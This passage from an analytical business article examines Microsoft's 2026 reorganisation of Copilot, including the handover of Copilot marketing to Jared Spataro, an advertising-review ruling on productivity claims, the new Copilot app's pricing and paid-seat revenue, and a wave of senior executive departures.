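Such a test is harder for the Super Bowl because the network shows the game to the whole country at once. An advertiser can still withhold a commercial from some people watching a stream, or later run it more often in some regions than in others and compare the results. Microsoft has not published results from such a test for any Copilot campaign. Jason Wong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Forgash that it would be hard for Copilot to overtake ChatGPT among consumers, but he was assessing the market and did not measure the influencers' effect.

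### A ruling on productivity claims and the Copilot name

Microsoft had already been faulted for confusing what users reported with what a product had done. In 2025, the National Advertising Division, the part of BBB National Programs that reviews advertising claims, examined claims about Microsoft 365 Copilot on the company's website as part of its routine monitoring. Microsoft told the reviewers that the claims were mainly for people who make IT and business decisions.

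One claim was that 67, 70 and 75 per cent of users "say they are more productive" after six, ten and more than ten weeks. It came from a survey of 885 business users, who rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the National Advertising Division accepted that the survey showed users felt more productive. But knowing that Copilot is meant to make them productive may influence people's answers, and the precise percentages and periods made the claim look like a measurement of productivity, despite the word "say". The Division recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

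The survey may have had another weakness, which the decision does not mention. Microsoft compared people who had used Copilot for different lengths of time. If people who disliked it had stopped using it before the tenth week, those who had used it longest would look happiest even if nobody's opinion had improved.

During the review, Microsoft permanently withdrew five other claims, including that Copilot made everyday tasks 29 per cent faster and that it would return 112 to 457 per cent on a customer's investment over three years, so the reviewers did not decide whether those five claims were true.

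The reviewers did find good support for Microsoft's claims that Copilot could summarise documents and draft new text. Microsoft had not made clear that Copilot could summarise at most 80,000 words and rewrite at most 3,000, but its usage data showed that very few people reached these limits.

The last issue was that Microsoft used the name "Copilot" both for the assistants inside Word and PowerPoint and for Business Chat, a separate chatbot for work. The assistant in Word could create a document, but Business Chat could only produce text, which the user had to copy into Word by hand. Yet Microsoft advertised Copilot as "working seamlessly across all your data". The reviewers concluded that customers would not necessarily understand the difference, and recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose what Business Chat could not do.

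They based this on their own reading of the advertisements. They had no survey of confused customers, and the limited feedback Microsoft supplied showed no confusion. Microsoft disagreed with their conclusions about its wording but agreed to follow the recommendations. Microsoft had renamed Business Chat "Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat" by the time of the decision.

The case was about products for organisations, so it does not prove that the public confused the consumer and business versions. But consumers could easily run into the same problem. Someone who liked the football scout's spreadsheet in February 2026 and downloaded the free Copilot app would have got a different assistant from the one inside Excel, under the same name.

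## Why did Copilot marketing go to Jared Spataro, with no successor hired?

By August 2026 Microsoft was already dealing with that confusion by merging the two apps. It has not publicly explained why Spataro got the marketing, or why Microsoft AI needs no new CMO. The only explanation so far comes from unnamed people cited by Infobae, who said Microsoft was reorganising its marketing teams alongside the merger. Their account fits what is known about who runs Copilot and who pays for it.

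### The reorganisation of March 2026

Rajesh Jha, who developed the business version of Copilot, and Suleyman, who developed the consumer version, both gave up those responsibilities within a week in March 2026.

Jha's departure was announced first. On 12 March, Jha and Nadella (2026) told employees in *Microsoft announces Experiences + Devices leadership changes* that Jha was retiring after more than 35 years at the company and would hand over on 1 July. Four executives, including Perry Clarke, Charles Lamanna and Ryan Roslansky, would report directly to Nadella.

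On 17 March Nadella announced that he was joining the consumer and business sides of Copilot into "one unified effort" with four parts. Microsoft published his memo together with one from Suleyman. Jacob Andreou took charge of what Nadella called the Copilot experience, meaning the assistant as people see and use it, at home and at work. Roslansky, Clarke and Lamanna shared the Microsoft 365 apps and the platform underneath Copilot. Suleyman kept the AI models and was to spend the next five years improving them. (Roslansky is now leaving too, and three executives have moved to Lamanna and Andreou, as Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*.)

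Andreou was 33 and had been at Microsoft for only a year, leading product and growth in Suleyman's division. Before that he was a senior vice president at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. He now reported to Nadella, with a "dotted line" (a secondary reporting line without the final say) to Suleyman. By late June he oversaw 11,000 people, according to *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (Constantin, 2026). All of Microsoft AI had about 10,000 people in January.

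Nadella said he wanted a simpler and more powerful product. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported that Microsoft was in a hurry to improve Copilot and get more people to use it. *Microsoft Consolidates AI Leadership Towards a Unified Copilot Vision* (Parker, 2026) reports that customers had also complained that the various Copilots behaved inconsistently.

Neither memo mentions a marketing department, but Nadella gave Andreou responsibility for "growth", along with design, product and engineering. Growth teams in software companies try to get people to start using a product and keep coming back, often by changing the product itself. A consumer marketing chief has the same goal, so Andreou's job overlapped with Mallard's.

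Suleyman wrote that a new Copilot leadership team would allow Microsoft to "focus our brand strategy" as well as its product plans and models. The team did not include Mallard. Its five members, Suleyman, Andreou, Lamanna, Clarke and Roslansky, all ran product or engineering groups.

### What was left for Microsoft AI's marketing chief

Judging from the two memos, the CMO of Microsoft AI now seemed to belong to a division that no longer ran its best-known product, though Microsoft has not put it that way in any statement.

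Microsoft did not say whom Mallard reported to after March, which weakens the inference. Suleyman wrote that he would stay involved in the daily running of the division and would support Andreou on product strategy. Mallard may have stayed with Suleyman or followed Copilot into Andreou's organisation or Mehdi's. If she stayed, her division had lost the main product she had joined to market, and if she moved, her title no longer described her work. Either way, the post made less sense than it had in January. That would be a reason for Microsoft not to fill it again, but it is not evidence of why she left.

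The models that Suleyman kept also need marketing, but their buyers are mostly developers and IT departments. He promised versions tuned for companies, and on the July earnings call Nadella presented more than a dozen new models as cheap to run for business use, according to Microsoft's transcript. Mallard's experience at Pinterest and Athleta would have helped less with those buyers than with the public.

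The division also kept Bing, according to the Indian magazine Business Today (2026). Bing is a substantial business. *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %*, from the French trade site ChannelNews, puts Microsoft's search and advertising revenue at $6.6 billion for the three months to September 2026, though that includes advertising on LinkedIn.

Mehdi listed Bing and Edge among his products, but he is leaving too, and in Infobae's account, Spataro takes over only Copilot. No public announcement seems to name the person who markets Bing now.

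### Spataro's record

Spataro has worked for years on the products Microsoft sells to employers. He was corporate vice president for Microsoft 365, according to an old author page at Microsoft. By September 2024 he held the same rank for "AI at Work", and he announced the business assistant's second big release in Spataro (2024), *Microsoft 365 Copilot enters wave 2 with new capabilities*. He and Nadella presented it together, according to Microsoft's transcript.

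Spataro's record with Copilot is mixed. At the 2024 event, Nadella said that customers were taking up Copilot faster than any earlier addition to the Microsoft 365 range. Yet by June 2026 only about 4.5 per cent of the 450 million Microsoft 365 customers were paying for it, according to Herrera (2026) in *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy*. Both can be true if the earlier additions also spread slowly. In 2024 Spataro also promoted Business Chat, a feature whose name the advertising reviewers later cited as an example of a confusing one.

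The most recent figures are better, with Microsoft's paid Copilot seats rising from 20 million in April 2026 to more than 30 million by the end of July. But sales staff, prices and improvements to the software also affect seat numbers, so they are no more reliable a measure of Spataro's marketing than the Super Bowl reviews were of Mallard's.

Taking over consumer Copilot did not obviously change Spataro's position. In late September, five weeks after the news of the handover, The Indian Express still called him chief marketing officer of AI at work.

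### The product he now has to sell

On 25 September 2026 Microsoft presented the new Copilot, which combines the consumer app and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, according to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*. It has three tabs:

- Home is for asking questions and for handing longer jobs to a tool named Cowork.
- Code builds a small program, such as a tracker or a dashboard, from a description in ordinary language.
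- Autopilot is an agent, an AI system that acts without waiting for each instruction. The user gives it a name, a role and a goal, and it goes on working after the user has logged off.

The pricing is harder to explain than the app. An ordinary Copilot licence covers chat and the assistant inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. Cowork, Code and Autopilot cost extra, depending on how much people use them. The licence therefore covers a question typed into Home, but a job handed to Cowork from the same tab adds a charge. Office Watch's *Microsoft's Copilot Super App* (2026) treats the billing as bigger news than the features.

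The Copilot app has a free version, but users need a subscription or a workplace licence for the full range of features, Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*. Private individuals will also pay by usage for the most autonomous features.

Microsoft decided to turn on usage billing by default for firms with up to 300 seats. *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) reported a planned start date of 2 November, which Microsoft then postponed to 1 December. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*), but resellers can set it to zero.

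Chris Regan, who runs a Microsoft reseller in New Jersey, told Millward that most of his customers stay within what their licences include. But some users, including some he never expected to, reach their quota a week into the month and ask for more.

A Copilot marketer has to sell an employer a subscription and then interest the staff in features that cost more, without alarming the employer about the bill. Nadella said in October that he did not want customers to "overbuy one thing". This kind of marketing is much more familiar to Spataro, who has marketed office software to companies, than to Mallard, who has marketed a free app and sportswear.

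Spataro told The Verge, in a remark The Indian Express quoted, that Office had "defined work for the PC era" and that the new Copilot was to do the same for the AI era. The comparison makes some sense as marketing, since Microsoft sells Office to households and companies under one name, and many people first want Word at home because they know it from school or work. It is weaker when people have already chosen another product for home use, as hundreds of millions have with ChatGPT.

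The comparison was also entirely about work, as was most of what followed. At Microsoft's Ignite conference in San Francisco on 17 November, Nadella called Copilot "the new operating system for work", according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*. The headline on Microsoft's own summary of the Copilot news included the phrase "intelligence built for work".

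By then Home was generally available, as was a feature that puts Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside the Copilot app. Code and Autopilot were still being rolled out only to customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. So eight weeks after the announcement, Spataro could offer most customers only one of the three tabs.

### How much money is in the paid seats?

Herrera's figure of 4.5 per cent of 450 million customers comes to just over 20 million paid seats. This agrees with the 20 million that the Polish technology site Spider's Web gives for April in *Microsoft robi Super Aplikację. Ekspresyjny blob musiał zniknąć* (2026).

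In July 2026 Copilot still cost large customers $30 per user per month, and firms with fewer than 300 seats paid about $21, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft 365 Copilot adoption is under 4.5% after 3 years* (2026). At $30 a month, 20 million seats would bring in about $7.2 billion a year. The real sum must be lower, because some seats belong to small firms and very large customers usually negotiate discounts.

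That estimate was out of date within weeks. On 29 July Nadella announced more than 30 million paid seats.

| Paid seats | Yearly revenue if every seat cost $21 a month | Yearly revenue if every seat cost $30 a month |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 million (4.5% of 450 million) | $5.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 30 million (July 2026) | $7.6 billion | $10.8 billion |

Microsoft gave no new total for Copilot seats with its results for July to September. It had 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats by then, according to *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026). The July figure of 30 million Copilot seats would be 6.4 per cent of that, and the true share is probably higher, because Amy Hood said Copilot revenue was growing faster than in the previous quarter.

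Hood also mentioned E7, a package that combines Copilot with security software and tools for managing agents. It already has millions of paid seats, according to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. She did not say how much of E7's price counts as Copilot revenue, which makes the estimate less reliable.

Microsoft now charges for Copilot usage as well as seats, and the number of customers paying for usage rose by more than 75 per cent in the quarter. Microsoft did not publish how much they paid. Microsoft 365 cloud services for companies and households brought in $27.8 billion that quarter, according to ChannelNews. At full price, 30 million seats would bring in $2.7 billion a quarter, or about a tenth of that. Copilot is still a fairly small part of the business, but employers already pay billions for it.

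Microsoft does not publish consumer Copilot's revenue. Sensor Tower's data implied roughly 38 million monthly users in May. Each would have to bring in about $24 a month to match the $10.8 billion, and most use the free version.

Households do pay for Microsoft 365 subscriptions that include Copilot features. Revenue from those subscriptions rose by 17 per cent in the September quarter, after rising by 24 per cent in the quarter before. Hood attributed the slowdown to a price increase a year earlier, which was starting to drop out of the comparison. Part of the growth had therefore come from higher prices.

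### The case for one head of marketing

The best argument for giving all Copilot marketing to Spataro is that there is now only one app. If it had two marketing chiefs, they would have to agree on its name, its price and every claim about what it can do. Customers had already noticed inconsistencies between the Copilots.

The old division would also have been hard to maintain, because an employee may use the same Copilot app to work on a spreadsheet in the afternoon and plan a holiday in the evening. If one campaign presented the app as a friendly companion and the other as a serious tool, at least one of them would be inaccurate.

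Revenue also favors a focus on business customers. In early December, Judson Althoff, who heads the commercial business, told investors that Volkswagen was deploying 300,000 Copilot seats, as MarketBeat's *Microsoft’s Copilot Daily Users Surge 5-Fold as Outage Hits Cloud Metric* reported. At full price, those seats would cost $108 million a year. To earn as much from individuals, Microsoft would need 450,000 subscribers at $20 a month, the original price of Copilot Pro. Volkswagen surely pays less than full price, but even if it pays half, Microsoft would need 225,000 individual subscribers to earn the same amount.

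In September, Microsoft announced two new financial reporting segments, divided along similar lines. "Agents and Infra" contains cloud services, business software and AI, and brings in 83 per cent of revenue. "Devices and Consumer" contains Windows, Xbox and search advertising. Hood reported household Microsoft 365 subscriptions under "Agents and Infra", alongside the business products. The segments don't determine who markets each product, but they suggest that Microsoft's management had stopped treating consumer Copilot as a consumer business.

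### The case against

Marketers reach consumers differently from companies, which buy Copilot after talks with sales staff, a trial and a security review. A consumer may download the app after seeing a video and delete it the same evening. Microsoft had paid influencers to promote Copilot to consumers, but it was still far behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among them. One could argue that Microsoft most needed a senior marketer for the consumer market, where it was weakest.

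Spataro's description of Autopilot in September shows the problem. He said it "lives in your tenant with its own identity, memory, computer, and workspace". A tenant is an organisation's own closed-off area in Microsoft's cloud, so an IT manager hears a promise about security. Most people at home probably don't know that meaning of the word.

According to Spider's Web, Microsoft began removing podcasts, in-depth search, shared conversations and Mico, an animated character in voice mode, from the consumer app on 18 August, the day before Mallard's departure became public. The shared conversations were apparently Groups, the feature that Alix Earle had promoted. For business users, the main changes were a new name, icon and web address.

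Andreou thought such features weren't worth keeping. In a memo that The Information obtained, he wrote that his team had "stripped out what wasn't working" and that Copilot should concentrate on "real work", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race*. Dropping unpopular features is sensible, but it leaves a consumer marketer with less to talk about. In November Microsoft announced shared spaces again, this time for teams at work.

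The timing may also be poor. Herrera reported that Meta's Muse app was having early success with agents that handle consumers' food orders and bank statements. Microsoft's Autopilot does similar things, but for project updates and overdue tasks rather than people's private lives.

A single marketing chief has to divide a limited budget between employers and private users. If an extra million dollars spent on employers brings in more revenue this year than the same million spent on private users, he will be tempted to spend it on employers every year. Each decision would be reasonable on its own, but after several years hardly anyone may be using Copilot at home, and people who prefer another assistant there may start asking for it at work.

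An industry report cited by Windows Latest found that only 20 to 30 per cent of office workers with paid seats opened Copilot each week, or four to six million people out of 20 million. Nadella was much more positive in July, saying that average weekly engagement was on a par with Outlook and Teams. He did not define engagement, so the two claims are hard to compare. If the report's figure is roughly right, Microsoft has to persuade individual employees to use Copilot after their employer has bought it, and that is work for a consumer marketer.

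On balance, the arguments favour putting one person in charge, and that person should come from the business side as long as employers bring in most of the money. But Microsoft may still need a senior consumer marketer under Spataro. It has not said who fills that role, though Mark D'Arcy, the creative director, might if he is still there.

Suleyman wrote in his March memo that every user, "whether at home or at work", would be able to enjoy the full benefit of what the company was building. This is the closest Microsoft has come to publishing an answer. On this view, private users lose nothing when Microsoft designs Copilot for work, because they get the better product too.

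But Suleyman was promising access. He offered no evidence that people at home wanted a tool built for the office, and Microsoft has not published any since. His promise looks only partly fulfilled. Windows Central's *Microsoft just rethought its entire AI strategy* reported that individual Premium and Pro subscribers will get "some or all" of the new features, depending on what they pay for, and expected business customers to benefit most. As of September, Microsoft planned to offer those individual subscribers a test version of Code before the end of the year.

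## Is her exit part of a wider turnover at Microsoft?

By the time Microsoft presented the new Copilot in September 2026, Jha had retired, Mehdi had announced he would leave, and Mallard had given up her post. Within a week Roslansky, who ran the Office side of the product, was leaving too. All four had worked on Copilot. But the year's departures may not share a single cause, since people also left gaming, research and human resources, and they gave quite different reasons.

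### Who left in 2026

| Executive | Announced | Length of service | Stated reason | What became of the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phil Spencer, head of gaming | 20 February | 38 years | Retirement | Asha Sharma took over |
| Sarah Bond, president of Xbox | 20 February | Nearly nine years with Xbox | "To begin a new chapter" | Unclear |
| Rajesh Jha, head of Windows and Office products | 12 March | More than 35 years | Retirement | Four deputies divided it |
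| Lindsay-Rae McIntyre, chief diversity officer | 25 March | Not given | A job at another company | Leslie Lawson Sims took over |
| Yusuf Mehdi, consumer CMO | May | 35 years | His "next adventure" | He stays until June 2027 |
| Frank Shaw, head of communications | 11 September | 17 years | Time to try something new | Communications moved to Brad Smith |
| Ryan Roslansky, head of Office and LinkedIn | About 1 October | Nearly 18 years, mostly at LinkedIn | His family's life in California | Two colleagues took over three of his managers |

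Spencer told Nadella in autumn 2025 that he was thinking of stepping back, according to the memos that Microsoft (2026) published. He also announced Bond's departure in his farewell. PocketGamer.biz's *Phil Spencer retires as ex-Instacart COO takes top job at Microsoft Gaming* reported that Microsoft gave no official reason for her exit, which was described only as a "new chapter". She had not fully left by May, when she was a "special advisor" to Sharma.

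Jha's four deputies now report to Nadella, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Windows and Devices lead now reports directly to CEO Satya Nadella*. Microsoft therefore removed a layer of management as well as a manager. McIntyre left to run human resources elsewhere, according to Goreja's *Microsoft overhauls HR team, calls for faster pace in AI-driven era* (2026).

Mehdi is leaving, but in the May memo that Windows Central published, he promised to work through the next fiscal year, which ends in June 2027, on Windows, Microsoft 365 subscriptions and "our One Copilot vision". Three months later, Spataro had reportedly taken over Copilot's marketing.

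Shaw has worked at Microsoft for less time than the headlines suggest. *Microsoft head of communications Frank Shaw leaving after nearly 30 years* (Herrera, 2026) includes in that total 12 years he spent at an outside public relations agency that worked closely with Microsoft. Shaw, 64, plans to stay until the end of the year and has not decided what to do next.

Two more executives, Microsoft Science president Peter Lee and EVP Ryan Roslansky, announced their departures in the same week in the autumn (Stiffler, 2026, *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*). After 16 years at Microsoft, Lee plans to advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on AI (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*).

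Helen Chiang left Xbox after 21 years at Microsoft and only a few months as Xbox's chief operating officer. In Hindustan Times' *Former Xbox COO Helen Chiang, who spent 21 years at Microsoft*, Chiang denies reports that Microsoft fired her for breaking company policy, and the company has not published any details.

That makes ten people, including Mallard. Some lists of departures also include Charlie Bell, who ran Microsoft's 10,000-person security division, but he was still at the company. Nadella wrote in Microsoft's *Updates in two of our core priorities* (2026) that Bell wanted to be an engineer again instead of running an organisation. Hayete Gallot came from Google to replace him.

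### The end of the senior leadership team

Nadella also changed the group of executives he ran the company with. For decades, Microsoft had a senior leadership team of people who managed large businesses and reported to the chief executive. In May 2026, a person who works closely with Nadella said Microsoft had "quietly retired" the team, according to Business Insider's *Microsoft’s AI Reboot Reshapes Satya Nadella’s Leadership Team* (2026). The exact date of the change is not public.

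Smaller groups took its place. Nadella meets at least weekly with president Brad Smith, chief financial officer Amy Hood, head of personnel Amy Coleman and commercial chief Judson Althoff to discuss company-wide operations and governance. About 35 engineering and product leaders form a second group. A third consists of Lamanna, Andreou and Roslansky, who had a separate weekly meeting with Nadella about Copilot.

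No marketing executive belongs to the five-person corporate group or the three-person Copilot group. Numoto, the company CMO, reports to Althoff for most of his work, so marketing is represented indirectly, through Althoff. The engineering group, as described, has no obvious place for a marketer either.

Nadella had been studying start-ups and had called Microsoft's size "a massive disadvantage" in AI. In a start-up, the people who design a product, write its code and decide what to build next often work in the same room. At Microsoft, which has 220,000 employees, a decision could pass through several managers before it reached someone with the authority to make it. The new groups are meant to shorten that process. Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown University, told Business Insider that he could not think of a large company that had done this particularly well.

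Business Insider also saw an organisation chart on which Suleyman had about 650 employees, compared with about 10,000 in January. The Next Web's *Nadella quietly dismantled Microsoft’s leadership structure*, which relies on the same reporting, describes the division as absorbed into the wider engineering organisation. That may overstate the change, since Suleyman still has his title and his superintelligence group. But the drop in headcount is another reason the division might not need its own marketing chief.

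### Communications moves out of marketing

In September Nadella moved the communications team out of Numoto's marketing group and put it under Brad Smith. The team deals with journalists, prepares executives for interviews and answers for the company when something goes wrong. *Internal memos* (Bishop, 2026) reported the change on 24 September, a day before Microsoft presented the new Copilot.

Nadella told staff that he wanted a fundamentally new approach, in which employees would play a bigger part in telling the company's story. Bishop's headline calls this a push to "build in public", a phrase start-ups use for showing people an unfinished product. This is a plausible reason to loosen central control over what employees say, but it is less obvious why it requires moving the department to Smith, since a marketing group could presumably have done the same thing.

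The move partly reversed Nadella's decision a year earlier to put marketing under Althoff while Numoto kept reporting directly to Nadella on communications. Communications is still one step from Nadella, but Smith, unlike Numoto, attends the weekly meeting of five.

Shaw's departure became public 13 days before the move. He and Numoto had been discussing his departure for some time, so Shaw may have known that his department would change hands, or Nadella may have used the vacancy to move it. Numoto lost his head of communications, and then the department itself, four months after his consumer marketing chief had announced that he was leaving.

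### Which posts survived?

If these were ordinary retirements and career moves, Microsoft would mostly have put one new person into each job, as it did for Spencer and McIntyre.

Four people took over Jha's job. When Roslansky, one of the four, resigned, Lamanna and Andreou took over part of his share, while LinkedIn kept its existing leaders, according to Millward. So some of Jha's work changed hands twice in about seven months. If the reports about Spataro are right, Mallard's job also went to an executive already at Microsoft. Shaw's department now reports to a different executive.

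Microsoft refilled two posts and reorganised the work of four others. The rest are harder to classify because Mehdi still has a job and Lee's and Chiang's exits are very recent. Bond had been both president and chief operating officer of Xbox, according to PocketGamer.biz. Chiang became chief operating officer in July and left a few months later.

This is a small sample, and "reorganised" covers changes of different sizes. Giving Jha's four deputies direct access to Nadella is a bigger change than moving three of Roslansky's managers. Still, Microsoft clearly did more than replace people who had left.

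### Are ten departures a lot?

Whether her exit is part of a wider turnover depends on how many people could have left. Nadella's corporate and engineering groups together have about 40 members. If members stay eight years on average, about five leave in a typical year, and ten departures would be twice the usual number. But Mallard ran marketing for one division, so a count that includes her must also include the executives at her level who stayed, which could easily double the size of the group.

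| Executives in the group | Average stay in post | Departures in a typical year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 years | 5 |
| 40 | 5 years | 8 |
| 80 | 8 years | 10 |
| 80 | 5 years | 16 |

These figures are invented to show how much the answer depends on them. Some variation from year to year is normal. If everyone is equally likely to leave and nobody's exit affects anyone else's, a group of 40 people who stay eight years on average would lose ten or more in 2 or 3 per cent of years. If they stay five years on average, that would happen in more than a quarter of years. A group of 80 who stay eight years on average would lose ten people in an average year.

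In reality, the executives were not equally likely to leave. Spencer and Jha had each been at Microsoft for more than 35 years, and people with careers that long retire more often than people in their forties. The exits also may not have been independent, because one reorganisation can make several jobs less attractive at once.

The count also depends on who is included. The ten include Mehdi, who will not leave until 2027. The names come from news coverage, and reporters who have noticed a few departures will look for more. MediaPost's *Microsoft Consumer CMO To Leave, Hints At Changes To Windows OS* called Mehdi the latest of many senior executives to depart, and its examples included Bell, who had only changed jobs.

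So the number alone doesn't show that 2026 was exceptional. The loss of so many people near Copilot is more striking, although Nadella had reorganised that product more than most.

### Seven months in a marketing post

Mallard's stay was very short compared with those of other Microsoft marketing executives. Capossela was company CMO for ten years, according to Nadella. Mehdi has had the consumer title since 2018. Numoto had been company CMO for nearly three years when the news about Mallard broke. Mallard had previously spent seven years at Pinterest.

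These few careers, mostly long ones, are a poor guide to marketing chiefs in general, partly because someone who leaves a post after a year is less likely to become well known in it.

Even where long stays are normal, some people will leave early. If a company's marketing chiefs stayed four years on average and were equally likely to leave in any month, about one in seven would be gone within seven months. New executives probably leave less often than that, since they and their employer have just chosen each other. But a parent's illness has nothing to do with how long somebody has been in the job, so the simple model is reasonable for departures of that kind.

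### A redesign, or ten separate decisions?

For months before most of these exits, Nadella had been pressing his executives to accept a heavier workload and a more demanding culture, or leave. Business Insider first reported the ultimatum in December 2025.

Satya Nadella has been just as open with the rest of the staff. In NDTV Profit's *Satya Nadella On Microsoft's Big Buyout*, he says that team sizes and ways of working will change, and that some parts of the company have been slow to accept this. Microsoft made its first buyout offer in April, to its longest-serving employees. A later offer had no minimum age or length of service. It covered about 60,000 people in four countries, over a quarter of the workforce, including general managers and some vice presidents.

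However, most of the ten gave their own reasons for leaving. McIntyre had another job, Lee is going to a racing team, and Spencer and Jha retired after very long careers. A redesign around AI isn't needed to explain these departures.

The official accounts do not help much in choosing between the two explanations. Jha and Nadella had been working on Jha's succession "for some time". Nadella wrote that he and Bell had been planning Bell's move for some time, and Shaw used much the same words about his talks with Numoto. Nadella had already written this about Capossela in 2023. It may have been true each time, but companies also write this when they want a departure to look orderly. Even if it was true, the plan could have begun with the executive's wish to retire or with a hint from the boss.

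Roslansky's case shows that both explanations can be true of the same person. He wrote that leading the next phase would mean "being in Redmond full time, every day", while his family's life was in the San Francisco Bay Area. His reason was personal, but it became decisive because the job was changing.

What happened to Mallard's post fits the redesign well. Nadella had unified Copilot in March, her division had shrunk, and the reported decision to give her work to an existing executive resembles what happened to Jha's and Roslansky's work. But she was hardly one of the old guard whom Nadella wanted to move out, since she had not had a long career at Microsoft. She had also joined after he began demanding more of his executives, so she presumably knew what she was agreeing to.

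Mallard's reason for leaving, her father's health, supports treating her exit as a separate decision. Nobody has reported that Microsoft pushed her out or that the reorganisation influenced her. The usual argument for treating the exits as separate is that people retire after several decades, but that doesn't apply to Mallard, who had been at Microsoft for seven months.

Her advisory role until early 2027 looks typical of Microsoft that year. People familiar with the handovers told Business Insider that Nadella wanted some departing leaders to stay on for six to 12 months so the company would not lose their knowledge. Spencer, Jha and Roslansky all agreed to advise for a time. Mallard had known Microsoft for much less time than they had, so the company may have wanted her advice on the Copilot campaigns already under way, or may have offered her the same terms as the others.
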